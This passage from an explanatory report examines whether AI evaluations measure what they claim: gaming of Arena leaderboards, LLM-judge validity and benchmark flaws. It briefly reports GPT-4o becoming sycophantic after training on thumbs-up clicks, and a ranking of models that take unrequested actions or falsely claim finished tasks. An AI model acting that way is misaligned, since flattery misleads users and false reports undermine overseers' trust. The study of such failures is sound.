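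Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation and that the real advantage was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It added that the two copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a developer who picks the highest score benefits from exactly this noise. Arena's better argument is that new votes keep arriving after a release and gradually remove the advantage of a lucky start. For developers that had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it promised to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. It also said that any developer could test privately, within the limits of its capacity.

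New votes remove the effect of luck, but developers can still choose or train a model to suit Arena's voters. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Arena's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference and that Meta should have made this clearer. This version ranked lower when Arena adjusted its ranking for tone and emojis.

Singh and colleagues also trained a small model on different mixtures of data. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed opponent rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on 500 requests from Arena. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, barely changed, from 66.5% to 65.9%. They see this as evidence that the gain was specific to Arena. Arena objected that an LLM judge, not human voters, had decided the wins. The MMLU result is also weak evidence, because practice at answering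 chat requests probably wouldn't add much factual knowledge. Open-ended requests from another source would have been a better comparison.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the critics worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in Arena's rankings, and Arena now earns money by evaluating models for developers.

### When a rating becomes a target

The dispute is partly about Goodhart's law, which Singh and colleagues quote in its common version: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The danger is common, but how much damage it does depends on what besides the intended quality can raise the measure.

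Suppose one more unit of usefulness raises a chatbot's thumbs-up rate by two points, and one more unit of flattery raises it by one. If ordinary answers all flatter about equally, a validation study will find a high correlation between the rate and usefulness. The developer then trains the chatbot to raise the rate. If training can add five units of flattery as easily as one unit of usefulness, the same effort raises the rate by five points through flattery but only two through usefulness. Training therefore adds flattery, so the rate rises, the answers become no more useful, and the earlier correlation no longer holds. Hosking and colleagues found a hint of something similar in 2023. Llama 2, which its developer had trained on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers raters considered equally good.

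The sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, is a larger example. The updated model even fueled people's anger and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

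The clicks and the small A/B test measured people's behavior during actual use. This gives them an advantage over paid ratings, because the people are doing something they want to do. But a click records a reaction at one moment, often before the person knows whether the advice worked. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, which Willison quotes, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A code editor that counts accepted suggestions has the same problem if programmers delete the suggested lines an hour later.

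Since the rollback, OpenAI has committed to blocking a launch over a behavioral problem even when A/B tests look good. It also plans to let some users try a model and give direct feedback before release. The impressions of the expert testers, whose doubts OpenAI had overruled, weren't a precise measure of sycophancy either. But nobody had trained the model to please them, so their impressions could reveal something the clicks could not.

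### When preference is the construct

For some purposes, what people prefer is the quality that matters. If a person asks for a bedtime story and enjoys one version more, there may be no further fact about which is better. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) makes this case for images, calling users' preference the ultimate measure of a generative model. A book chapter on training from human feedback, published by Manning, defends style similarly, arguing that even if such training only makes models more fun, that is still "delivered value".

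This is a good defense of preference ratings, but only for claims about preference. Votes on Arena support the claim that its voters, reading two answers to their own requests, tend to choose one model over another. These voters may differ from a product's users because, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes, people choose whether to use Arena and whether to vote. Their requests are also unusual. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 that contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. When they wrote, the site limited requests to 12,000 characters, which would have excluded some of the company's longer complaints.

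Newer leaderboards collect votes in settings closer to ordinary work. *DSArena* (2026) describes Copilot Arena, where programmers compare code suggestions inside their editors. Scale AI's leaderboard collects comparisons during conversations and adjusts for how long answers take to load, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025). These leaderboards sample people and tasks better, but a programmer can still prefer code with a bug she hasn't noticed.

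Claims about correctness or safety need evidence other than preference votes. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) points out that these votes reward perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrain factual correctness, honesty and safety. Arena has started a separate ranking based on whether models take actions nobody asked for, attribute statements to the wrong source, or falsely claim to have finished a task. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026) reports that Claude Fable came ninth in the first version of this ranking. A Claude Fable model had led the preference ranking a month earlier.

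If the company's staff prefer model B in 60% of comparisons, they will probably be happier working with B. The company has to check the refunds to find out whether B also leads to fewer mistaken ones.

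## Do language-model judges measure the quality they name?

The company's staff need about a hundred hours to check both models' summaries of 200 complaints by hand. An LLM judge could score them in minutes, and the company could run it again whenever a supplier updates a model. Using the judge is worthwhile only if its "completeness" score rises and falls with how complete the summaries are.

### From a criterion to a score

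An evaluation with an LLM judge usually has five steps:

1. The evaluator chooses a criterion, such as "contains no false statements", and may add a definition or a rubric.
2. The evaluator writes a prompt that combines the criterion with the text to judge. For a complaint summary, the prompt should also include the complaint. Some prompts add a reference answer or a few scored examples.
3. The judge writes a response. It may score one text (pointwise judging), choose between two (pairwise) or rank several (listwise), and many prompts also ask for an explanation.
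4. A program called a parser extracts the verdict from the response. It needs a rule for responses such as "Both are fine, but A is a little clearer".
5. The program combines the verdicts into a score for each model, such as an average or a share of wins.

Some evaluators use the probabilities behind a verdict instead of the written verdict. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes a pairwise method that rescales the judge's probabilities of answering "1" and "2" so that they add up to 1. If the original probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the first text gets 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. When the judge is nearly undecided, both texts score close to 0.5, instead of one being counted as the winner.

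### Why agreement with people became the test

Early studies of LLM judges correlated the judges' scores with human ratings in existing datasets such as SummEval. Researchers already treated human ratings as the standard, and these datasets let them test a new judge without recruiting raters. The best-known result comes from MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended chat questions with human votes on pairs of answers. Strong judges agreed with more than 80% of human preferences, according to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). Such agreement is evidence of convergent validity, but in the review by Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, only 37% of the papers that used LLM judges compared the judge with people.

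A percentage of agreement can look better than it is. Suppose staff find a false statement in 10 of 100 summaries. A judge that approves every summary agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. Here it is 90%, the same as the observed agreement, so kappa is 0. But when nearly all the labels are the same, a few disagreements can make kappa very low. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) encountered this problem and also looked at the kinds of disagreement before keeping its judge.

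Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest kappa on MT-Bench, agreed with 84.9% of human votes but had a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. If the two options were equally common, though, correcting 84.9% agreement for chance would still give a kappa of 0.70. Ties probably explain much of the remaining gap, because the percentage excludes pairs that people called a tie and the kappa apparently includes them.

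The judge's agreement also needs a human baseline, and researchers often choose one that favors the judge. They measure the judge's agreement with the raters' combined score but measure the raters' agreement with each other. A combined score contains less noise than a single rater's scores, so agreement with it tends to be higher. If three raters correlate with one another at 0.57, a fourth rater just like them would correlate with their average at about 0.67 and would seem to outperform all three.

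He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made the comparison between judges and people fairer by holding out each human rater in turn and measuring agreement with the median of the others. They reanalyzed three datasets on code summaries, commit messages (notes that describe a change to a program) and code readability. The best judge from each original study fell below the human baseline overall. On code summaries that the raters disputed, GPT-4-turbo seemed to beat people, and so did a human rater put in its place. Selecting texts because certain raters disagree about them lowers those raters' agreement, which makes anyone outside the group look good by comparison.

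### Four assumptions

The position paper *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* argues that LLM judges spread before researchers had properly tested their validity, and identifies four assumptions behind their use.

People who use LLM judges assume that these can stand in for human judgment. The paper objects that human ratings often rest on vague or missing definitions, and that researchers change the task when they give it to a judge. SummEval's raters saw five summaries at once and scored them from 1 to 5, while later studies showed judges one or two summaries at a time, and some used scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. This is a strong objection to validating a judge on reused ratings, but a company can avoid most of it. The comparison is sound if the company's staff mark summaries against a written definition and the judge gets the same definition and complaint.

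Using LLMs as judges also assumes that they are capable evaluators. They often give plausible explanations for their verdicts, but the studies the paper reviews didn't test whether those explanations reflect how the judges reached the verdicts. Small changes to harmful outputs led some safety judges to label up to 100% of those outputs as harmless. The best defense of LLM judges is that checking can be easier than writing. For example, a model that would miss the deadline when summarizing a rambling complaint may still be able to tell whether a summary mentions May 3. The paper argues that a model's weakness at a task may also limit its ability to judge that task, which is plausible when the judge has to find the deadline itself.

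The paper also questions whether LLM judges are safe to use at scale. Developers use LLMs to write training data, to reward a model during training and to score the result. Judges tend to favor answers from their own model family, and this bias grows when the judge is closely related to the model that wrote the training data. Scores can then rise without a gain in quality. Human ratings can also fail as training targets, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o. A developer can reduce the risk by testing with an unrelated judge and keeping a set of examples graded by people out of training.

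The paper concedes that language-model judges are generally cheaper than people, but objects that using them harms others, including crowdworkers who lose income and communities affected by the judges' energy and water use. It also cites evidence of gender bias in judges. Of these problems, only the bias counts against validity under Messick's rule, because it changes scores for a reason unrelated to quality.

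### Judges that confuse criteria

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether judges score the criterion in the prompt. GPT-4 damaged each of 1,000 texts in 18 ways. Each kind of damage targeted one quality, for example by misspelling words, swapping sentences or contradicting the source. Forty people checked a sample to confirm which of 11 criteria each change should affect. Judges then scored both the original and the damaged texts.

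With GPT-3.5 as the judge, contradicting the source lowered a text's non-contradiction score by 3.68 points, as it should. But it also lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, although the grammar was fine. Swapping sentences lowered the coherence score by only 0.15 points. GPT-4 was better at lowering the score for the damaged quality but worse at keeping the other scores unchanged. Prometheus, a smaller model trained for judging, did worst on both.

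More detailed definitions made little difference to GPT-3.5's scores. Telling the judge to consider only the given criterion helped slightly and inconsistently. Similar patterns appeared even when the prompt contained no criterion, so the judges seem to have applied a general notion of quality to every task. These models are old, and the effect sizes are weak evidence about current judges. Varying the instructions in this way is still useful because it can reveal a confusion that correlations only suggest, such as the one between coherence and fluency in G-Eval's scores on SummEval.

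### Edits that should change a verdict and edits that shouldn't

In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen and colleagues set two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict must stay the same when an edit preserves the construct and change when an edit alters it. They define invariance (S) as the share of preserving edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and responsiveness (R) as the share of altering edits that change the verdict. A judge that gives every text the same verdict has an S of 1 and an R of 0, so it would get a perfect score on a test of invariance alone.

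Chen and colleagues' construct is whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. In the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults under 40," changing "adults under 40" to "adults" widens the claim's scope, and changing "may reduce" to "reduces" increases its strength. They used four kinds of scope edit and three kinds of strength edit. Other edits, meant to preserve the claim's scope and strength, changed the formatting, the formality or the order of the clauses.

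One model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked that they changed only the intended feature and left the facts the same. Three people then read 478 pairs of sentences without knowing which sentence was the original, and said which one, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed. Any two readers agreed 85% of the time on average. A majority confirmed the intended change in 246 of the 288 altering edits. Chen and colleagues kept 96 of the 190 preserving edits. Most of the others belonged to two types that made sentences longer, which they dropped because the readers agreed too little about whether the added words changed the claim.

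The judges again came from other model families. They graded each sentence, and Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts using a cut-off for each judge that kept S at 0.90 or higher.

| Judge | Invariance (S) | Responsiveness (R) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 |
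| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 |
| Average | 0.945 | 0.319 |

On average, the judges' verdicts changed for fewer than a third of the edits that altered the claim. All seven judges responded more to scope edits (0.383 on average) than to strength edits (0.262), and the 95% confidence interval for the gap was 0.05 to 0.19. Removing a hedge such as "may" had the least effect, at 0.210.

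Removing a hedge is very close to the mistake that the company's team leader remembered, when a summary turned "promised to look into a refund" into "promised a refund". Suppose 10% of model A's summaries make that mistake and none of model B's do. If the judge catches 21% of the mistakes and wrongly flags 5.5% of good summaries, the gap it reports is

true gap × (share caught − share wrongly flagged) = 10 × (0.21 − 0.055) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

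Even with 1,000 summaries from each model, the standard error of that gap would be about 1.1 points, so the gap could easily be noise. The judge would still agree with a perfect rater on 91% of the summaries, because most of them contain no such mistake, so the company could report high agreement and still be unable to tell which model invents promises.

### What surface features can predict

Agreement with human votes is also weak evidence that a judge measures quality when something other than quality predicts those votes. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs on answer length, counts of punctuation and formatting, and short runs of letters. On pairs of MT-Bench answers that people had compared, these programs picked the human favorite 67.4% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

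RewardBench, another set of answer pairs for testing judges, shows how hard it is to remove such clues. According to Chen and colleagues, it controls for length by requiring the better answer to be no longer than the worse one, but in the released data it is longer in 40.3% of pairs. Always choosing the shorter answer is right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench, which pairs good and bad answers in several styles, came closest to chance, at 54.7%.

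The MT-Bench figure doesn't mean that two thirds of the votes were about style, since a longer answer may win because it explains more. Runs of three to five letters also include short words and may reveal which model wrote an answer, so the programs could have learned to pick the stronger models. Norman and colleagues' best judges agreed with about 85% of MT-Bench votes, about 17 points more than the surface programs did on a slightly different set of pairs. Those 17 points are better evidence for a judge than the 85%. Chen and colleagues want researchers to report both a surface baseline and the level of human agreement.

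### What the experiment leaves open

Chen and colleagues chose cut-offs that guaranteed high invariance, so that result partly reflects the design of their experiment. It also doesn't cover padding, because they dropped the edits that added length. The low responsiveness is the more informative result, though it could have several causes.

The cut-off can hide a change in the judge's grade. If the cut-off is 3 and removing a hedge lowers a sentence's grade from 5 to 4, the verdict stays the same. An evaluator who averages grades would still see the drop.

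People might not have done much better on the judges' task. The human readers saw both versions side by side, while the judges graded each sentence separately. A person who reads "The drug reduces pain in adults under 40" in a batch of hundreds may not stop to ask whether the evidence supports "reduces". The experiment did not test people under those conditions, so we don't know whether they would have caught the many changes the judges missed.

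However, a model may miss a change even when it is given both versions. The model that checked the edits compared the versions side by side and labeled whether the second was broader in scope. It labeled the second version as broader for 24.1% of scope edits and 8.8% of strength edits. Nobody had confirmed by hand that all of these edits worked, and "The drug reduces pain" is arguably no broader in scope than "The drug may reduce pain", so the 8.8% probably understates what the model could detect.

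All seven judges are fairly small or cheap models, and the best was six times as responsive as the worst, so a stronger model might well do better. The results cover one construct and don't separate the paper's four domains. The abstract describes how prompts for accuracy affect scope and strength, but the paper says this experiment has not been run.

The company can test its own judge in much the same way. It could take 100 accurate summaries and make two versions of each, one with a false promise or a wrong amount and one with only the wording changed. The judge would score each version alongside the original complaint, and several staff members would independently do the same to provide the missing human baseline.

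### Statistics that describe the answers

An evaluator who has no correct verdicts to check a judge against may use reliability statistics from educational testing. Zhu showed that alpha can depend more on the answers than on the judge, and found the same problem in two statistics for tests with a pass mark. When the pass mark was five of the ten checklist points, 92.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's pass-or-fail decisions on the science answers in Zhu's study were correct.

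The dependability index for the same verdicts was 0.60, and their Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.81. The dependability index falls when many answers lie close to the pass mark. Livingston–Lewis accuracy estimates whether an answer would get the same result with a different sample of ten points. Neither calculation uses the correct verdicts, so neither figure measures the share of correct decisions, although both are easy to read that way. Perfect verdicts on the same answers would have scored lower, at 0.54 and 0.78.

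One answer in the experiment explained how a refrigerator works. It contained five of the ten points on its checklist, but the judge credited it with six, including an expansion valve that the answer never mentions. With a pass mark of six, the answer would have passed by mistake. Nearly all the judge's errors were of this kind. It accepted 10.4% of missing points and rejected 0.1% of points that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

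These error rates describe the judge itself and suggest rewriting the five lines as a remedy. A company with the same judge would learn from them that its completeness scores are too high, and that a model whose summaries omit more facts gets more undeserved credit. Zhu recommends also calculating any borrowed statistic on the correct verdicts, to see what a perfect judge would have scored.

### When the judge itself changes

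A score can also change because the evaluator replaced the judge. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax-M2 as judges of the same sets of answers. On LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46% for the smallest Qwen3 to 68% for the largest. On PandaLM, a more ordinary set, it stayed at about 77%. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before it on any dataset.

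Equal accuracy doesn't make two judges interchangeable. If each judges 86% of pairs correctly, they could disagree on as many as 28%, and their errors might favor different models. A company that replaces its judge should have the new one score some of last year's summaries before comparing this year's results with last year's.

Adding votes from the same judge barely helped in this study. The smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy on LLMBar rose from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with a majority vote of five, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Juries of different models also gained less than independent voters would have.

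Yang and colleagues saw much larger gains when two judges debated, but they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate, because the parser recorded a vote for answer A whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict. Nobody had kept the raw responses or counted how often this happened.

### What evaluators should write down

Better records would have answered that question. *LLJ Cards*, whose first author also led *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, offers 45 questions for people who use LLM judges, on five cards:

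- Context: what the evaluation is for, who will use it, and where the texts came from.
- Evaluation criteria: how the evaluator defined the concept, what the criteria miss, and whether anyone should be measuring this at all.
- Prototyping: which models and prompts the evaluator tried on a small set of ordinary and difficult cases, what changed as a result, and when the evaluator decided to stop.
- Pipeline: the judge's exact version and settings, the date of access, the full prompt, and the steps from response to final score.
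- Evaluation: how the evaluator checked the scores, when to check them again, and what harm a wrong result could do.

Chehbouni and colleagues ask for the version and date because suppliers may update or withdraw a model without notice. Their prototyping card follows the practice of human annotation projects, where a small pilot study often exposes a confusing guideline before anyone has paid for the full job.

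They haven't tested whether teams that fill in the cards end up with better judges. A team can answer "Have you tested your LLJ for validity?" with a correlation from someone else's dataset. But another researcher could still see from the card that this was the only evidence, and repeat the evaluation with the same prompt.

### Newer models and narrower questions

The newest models are much better than older ones at judging answers to questions that have a right answer. In tests by Norman and colleagues, GPT-4o, from 2024, judged 67% of the items in JudgeBench correctly, where the labels reflect objective correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both from early 2026, judged about 96% correctly. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the same three models' agreement with the labels, measured by kappa, was 0.45, 0.49 and 0.51. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on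 MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, so a judge that predicts preferences well may be poor at spotting errors.

The results of He and colleagues suggest that differences in people's tastes, which could limit how well any judge can do, don't fully explain the small gains on MT-Bench. Their original judges scored below the human baseline, so there was room to improve, but Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 showed no consistent gain over them.

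Stronger judges did help in *InsightPro* (2026), in which three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas on six qualities. The correlation with the experts rose from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra, while the experts correlated with one another at 0.57. If 0.59 is the average correlation with individual experts, GPT-6 Astra did as well as another expert would, but if it is the correlation with the experts' average scores, GPT-6 Astra fell short of the 0.67 that another expert should have reached. The exception was soundness, on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another, probably the quality that fluent writing can most easily make a mistaken proposal appear to have.

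Known biases have shrunk but not disappeared. In the study by Yang and colleagues, swapping the order of two answers changed 32% of verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model and 14.7% from the newest MiniMax model. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between verdicts and answer length in any of their 21 judges. Correlation is an imperfect test of length bias, though, because an unbiased judge would also favor longer answers when they are better. Yang and colleagues tested for this bias more directly by adding meaningless padding to answers. Their measure of bias was 0.55 for the smallest Qwen3 model and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models.

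A judge's verdict can be wrong even when the judge repeats it or other models agree with it. In tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a test-retest reliability above 0.95, but also one of the strongest tendencies to prefer an answer because of its position. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found that three LLM judges agreed with one another about legal reasoning far more than three human annotators did, and concluded that the judges shared their own pattern of judgment. The judges and the people still ranked the three systems in the same order. An evaluator could therefore have used the judges to rank the systems, but not to determine whether the reasoning was good enough.

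The best-validated judges tend to answer narrow questions. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) used LLM judges for three tasks, including deciding whether a model's formula matched a published one. Five experts labeled a sample of the cases without seeing the judges' verdicts. On all three tasks, the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

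This is a reason for the company to ask the judge whether a summary states each fact on the clerks' list, rather than how complete the summary is. The company would still have to check the total. If the judge is right about each of five facts 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all five right for only 77% of summaries. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) has people check the final labels because mostly correct decisions can still add up to a wrong result.

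## Do benchmarks measure the abilities they are named after?

Instead of using raters or LLM judges, the company could look up its two models' scores on public benchmarks. A program can check the answers on many benchmarks, which avoids problems such as tired raters or a judge biased toward long sentences. But suppliers usually advertise reasoning or language understanding rather than "87% on 1,000 multiple-choice questions". Even if the program scored every answer correctly, such claims need evidence that the questions measure those abilities.

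### The museum of everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) compare benchmarks for general abilities to a museum in the children's book that inspired their title. The museum claims to hold everything in the world, but it has a Carrot Room, a Tall Hall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They think the benchmarks resemble this museum because any dataset is finite and reflects the interests of the people who made it.

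One of their two main examples is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), along with its successor SuperGLUE. GLUE's designers informally asked colleagues for ideas, got 30 proposals, and narrowed them down largely on practical grounds such as licensing, file formats and whether models still had room to improve. The remaining tasks all involve judging a sentence or a pair of sentences, and all are in English. None tests pragmatics, how context affects what a speaker means. Yet in January 2021, after its model DeBERTa outscored humans on SuperGLUE, Microsoft called the result "an important milestone toward general AI".

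A pollster can learn about a country from 1,000 people, and the company can learn about a year's complaints from 200 of them, because both draw from a defined population by a rule. A dataset's finite size is therefore not a good objection by itself. But GLUE's designers had no list of everything that understanding English involves, so they had no defined population to sample. This is the stronger part of Raji and colleagues' argument. They would expect the tasks in a general test to follow from a theory of the ability, but they found what looked like convenience samples. In Messick's terms, such a test underrepresents its construct, to an extent that nobody can determine.

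Another problem is that averaging over tasks treats equal changes in accuracy as equally important. Raji and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who pointed out that 80% accuracy may be enough for classifying irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. A model that gains five points on irises and loses five on mushrooms keeps the same average.

"AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark" argues that adding more tasks to a benchmark would not make it a measure of general ability. It recommends limiting benchmarks to well-defined tasks and using other methods, such as error analysis and systematic test suites, for broader questions.

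### Salmon and racehorses

Individual items in a benchmark can also be flawed. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examined StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, the two stereotype benchmarks whose crowdworkers had to rely on their own idea of a stereotype. Both consist of paired sentences, one more stereotyped than the other. The score is the share of pairs in which a language model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and an ideal model would score 50%.

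One StereoSet item begins, "I really like Norweigan salmon," and offers two possible next sentences. In the "stereotype", an exchange student becomes the star of the art shows and drama performances, and in the "anti-stereotype", the student is the star of the football team. StereoSet labels this as a test about race. But Norwegian is a nationality, Norwegians are not a historically disadvantaged group, and neither continuation has anything to do with liking salmon. Correcting the spelling of "Norwegian" would not fix the main fault, which lies in what the item is supposed to test.

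CrowS-Pairs is supposed to cover stereotypes about historically disadvantaged groups in the United States. In one of its sentence pairs, Johnny has a feeling that the horse he bet on will win, and the horse is Scottish in one sentence and American in the other. Blodgett and colleagues note that they know of no oppressive power relation between Scottish and American horses.

Four of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 items from each set. They found that 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items, 6% of StereoSet's single-sentence items and none of its two-sentence items were free of faults. Ignoring typos and clumsy grammar raised these shares to at most 10%. For WinoBias and Winogender, two tests of gender stereotypes with items written by researchers, the shares were higher, between 22% and 58%.

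The samples are small, and a more lenient reader would pass more items. But bad items are particularly harmful because of how these benchmarks compute their scores. Suppose that 6% of items work and that the model chooses at random on the rest. A model that prefers the stereotype in every working item will score 0.06 × 100 + 0.94 × 50 = 53%, which looks close to the ideal 50%.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

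Bean and colleagues studied how common such weaknesses are. They searched 46,114 papers from leading conferences for benchmarks of language models, used GPT-4o mini to discard papers that clearly didn't qualify, and had 29 experts read the rest, which left 445 benchmarks.

For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon it is meant to measure (often a construct), the task the model has to do, the metric, and the claim its authors make. For GSM8K, the first three are multi-step mathematical reasoning, grade-school word problems, and exact match. A benchmark can be flawed in any of the four, and nearly every paper had a weakness in at least one.

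Most papers (78.2%) defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as definitions of "harmlessness" tend to be. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most people in the field would accept. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark was valid, and the reviewers counted even modest evidence, such as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

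The review stops at 2024, so it doesn't include the many newer tests of agents. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, would have been excluded for both its date and its lack of peer review.

The reviewers also didn't always agree. Two people read each of 46 papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a question with four possible answers, that would mean giving the same answer about 64% of the time. Deciding whether a paragraph counts as evidence of validity takes judgement, so other reviewers could easily have arrived at a figure several points above or below 53.4%. The 16.0% figure is probably more reliable because a paper either reports an error bar or doesn't.

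### Eight recommendations and one mathematics test

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and tried them out on GSM8K:

| Recommendation | What GSM8K's designers did | What Bean and colleagues would add |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | Said that the problems probe informal reasoning and require both reading comprehension and logic | A label on each problem for how much of each skill it needs |
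| Measure only the phenomenon | Gave their own model a calculator | A way to take arithmetic out of the score for everyone |
| Construct a representative dataset | Gave the problem writers varied prompts and had people check the results | Reworded versions of the problems |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Collected new problems | Nothing |
| Prepare for contamination | Took neither of the precautions in the next column | A canary string and a set of unpublished problems |
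| Use statistics to compare models | Collected many problems and reported standard deviations over several runs | Nothing |
| Analyze errors | Did no such analysis | A breakdown of the mistakes models make |
| Justify construct validity | Explained how the set improves on earlier ones in quality and size | A discussion of how school mathematics relates to logical reasoning |

The second recommendation concerns the abilities a task requires besides the one being measured. Suppose a problem asks how many pencils are left after a shop buys 14 boxes of 23 and sells 8. One model correctly sets up 14 × 23 − 8 but multiplies wrongly. Another adds 14 and 23 instead of multiplying them. Exact-match scoring gives both zero, although only the second model misunderstood the problem. Bean and colleagues suggest letting the model answer with the expression and having the scoring program calculate the result,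 314.

The required answer format can cause the same problem. GSM8K's format is simple, but 21.1% of the benchmarks in the review require a structured format such as JSON, which some models struggle to produce. Evaluators can test formatting separately or let the model try again when the format is wrong.

A benchmark is contaminated when its test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The model may then recall answers that it could not have worked out. Suppose model A can solve 60% of new problems but has memorized the answers to 30% of the test. It will score 0.30 × 100 + 0.70 × 60 = 72%. Model B has seen none of the test and can solve 70% of new problems, so it scores 70% and ranks below model A despite being better at solving new problems.

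Benchmark problems can end up in training data without cheating, because developers collect enormous amounts of text and popular tests get copied around the web. Some benchmarks include a canary string, a unique run of characters that developers can search for to filter the benchmark's files out of their training data. This only helps if copies keep the string and developers look for it. Keeping the problems unpublished is a better safeguard, as long as they stay that way.

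Bean and colleagues cite a study in which models did significantly worse on new problems similar to GSM8K's, and they consider contamination the likely reason. The new problems might also have been slightly harder, which an evaluator could check by giving both sets to people. A benchmark can also lose its value without any items leaking. Developers who spend years keeping whichever methods raise GSM8K scores will end up with methods that suit GSM8K, and canary strings can't detect this.

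Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, but that its validity as a measure of logical reasoning is less clear. They don't expect a benchmark to satisfy every recommendation, but they ask designers to publish the completed checklist and explain what they skipped. They haven't tested whether benchmarks built this way measure better.

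### One score, three claims

A benchmark can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) therefore start with the claim and work back to the test. *Validating Claims About AI*, Stanford HAI's version for policymakers, reduces the method to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

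Salaudeen and colleagues apply it to GPQA (the "GP" stands for "Google-proof"), a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry written by experts. Suppose a model gets 90% of the questions right.

The most modest claim is that **the model is accurate on multiple-choice questions in these sciences**. GPQA measures accuracy directly, so this claim doesn't involve a construct. The evaluator still needs to know whether the questions cover the subjects properly and whether the result would hold for other questions and formats. Salaudeen and colleagues consider only the evidence in the original GPQA paper, where experts did much better than non-experts. This suggests that the questions require specialist knowledge, but some topics may be missing, and the paper doesn't compare GPQA with other science tests.

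Suppose someone claims that a model with a higher GPQA score will do better in a PhD qualifying exam. An exam result can be measured directly, but GPQA doesn't measure it, so the claim needs evidence of criterion validity. An evaluator could get this evidence by giving both tests to a range of models and checking whether the scores correlate. The GPQA paper contains no such data.

If GPQA scores did correlate with exam results, the claim could stand without anyone settling what GPQA measures. Salaudeen and colleagues follow the testing theorists Lissitz and Samuelsen on this point and differ from Messick, who put every kind of evidence under construct validity. Their position is practical, and the correlation may be enough for a buyer who only wants a forecast. Its weakness is that a correlation can stop holding. If a developer trains a new model on thousands of GPQA-like questions, the model's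 GPQA score may rise while its exam result stays the same, and someone who never asked why the two were correlated would have no reason to expect that.

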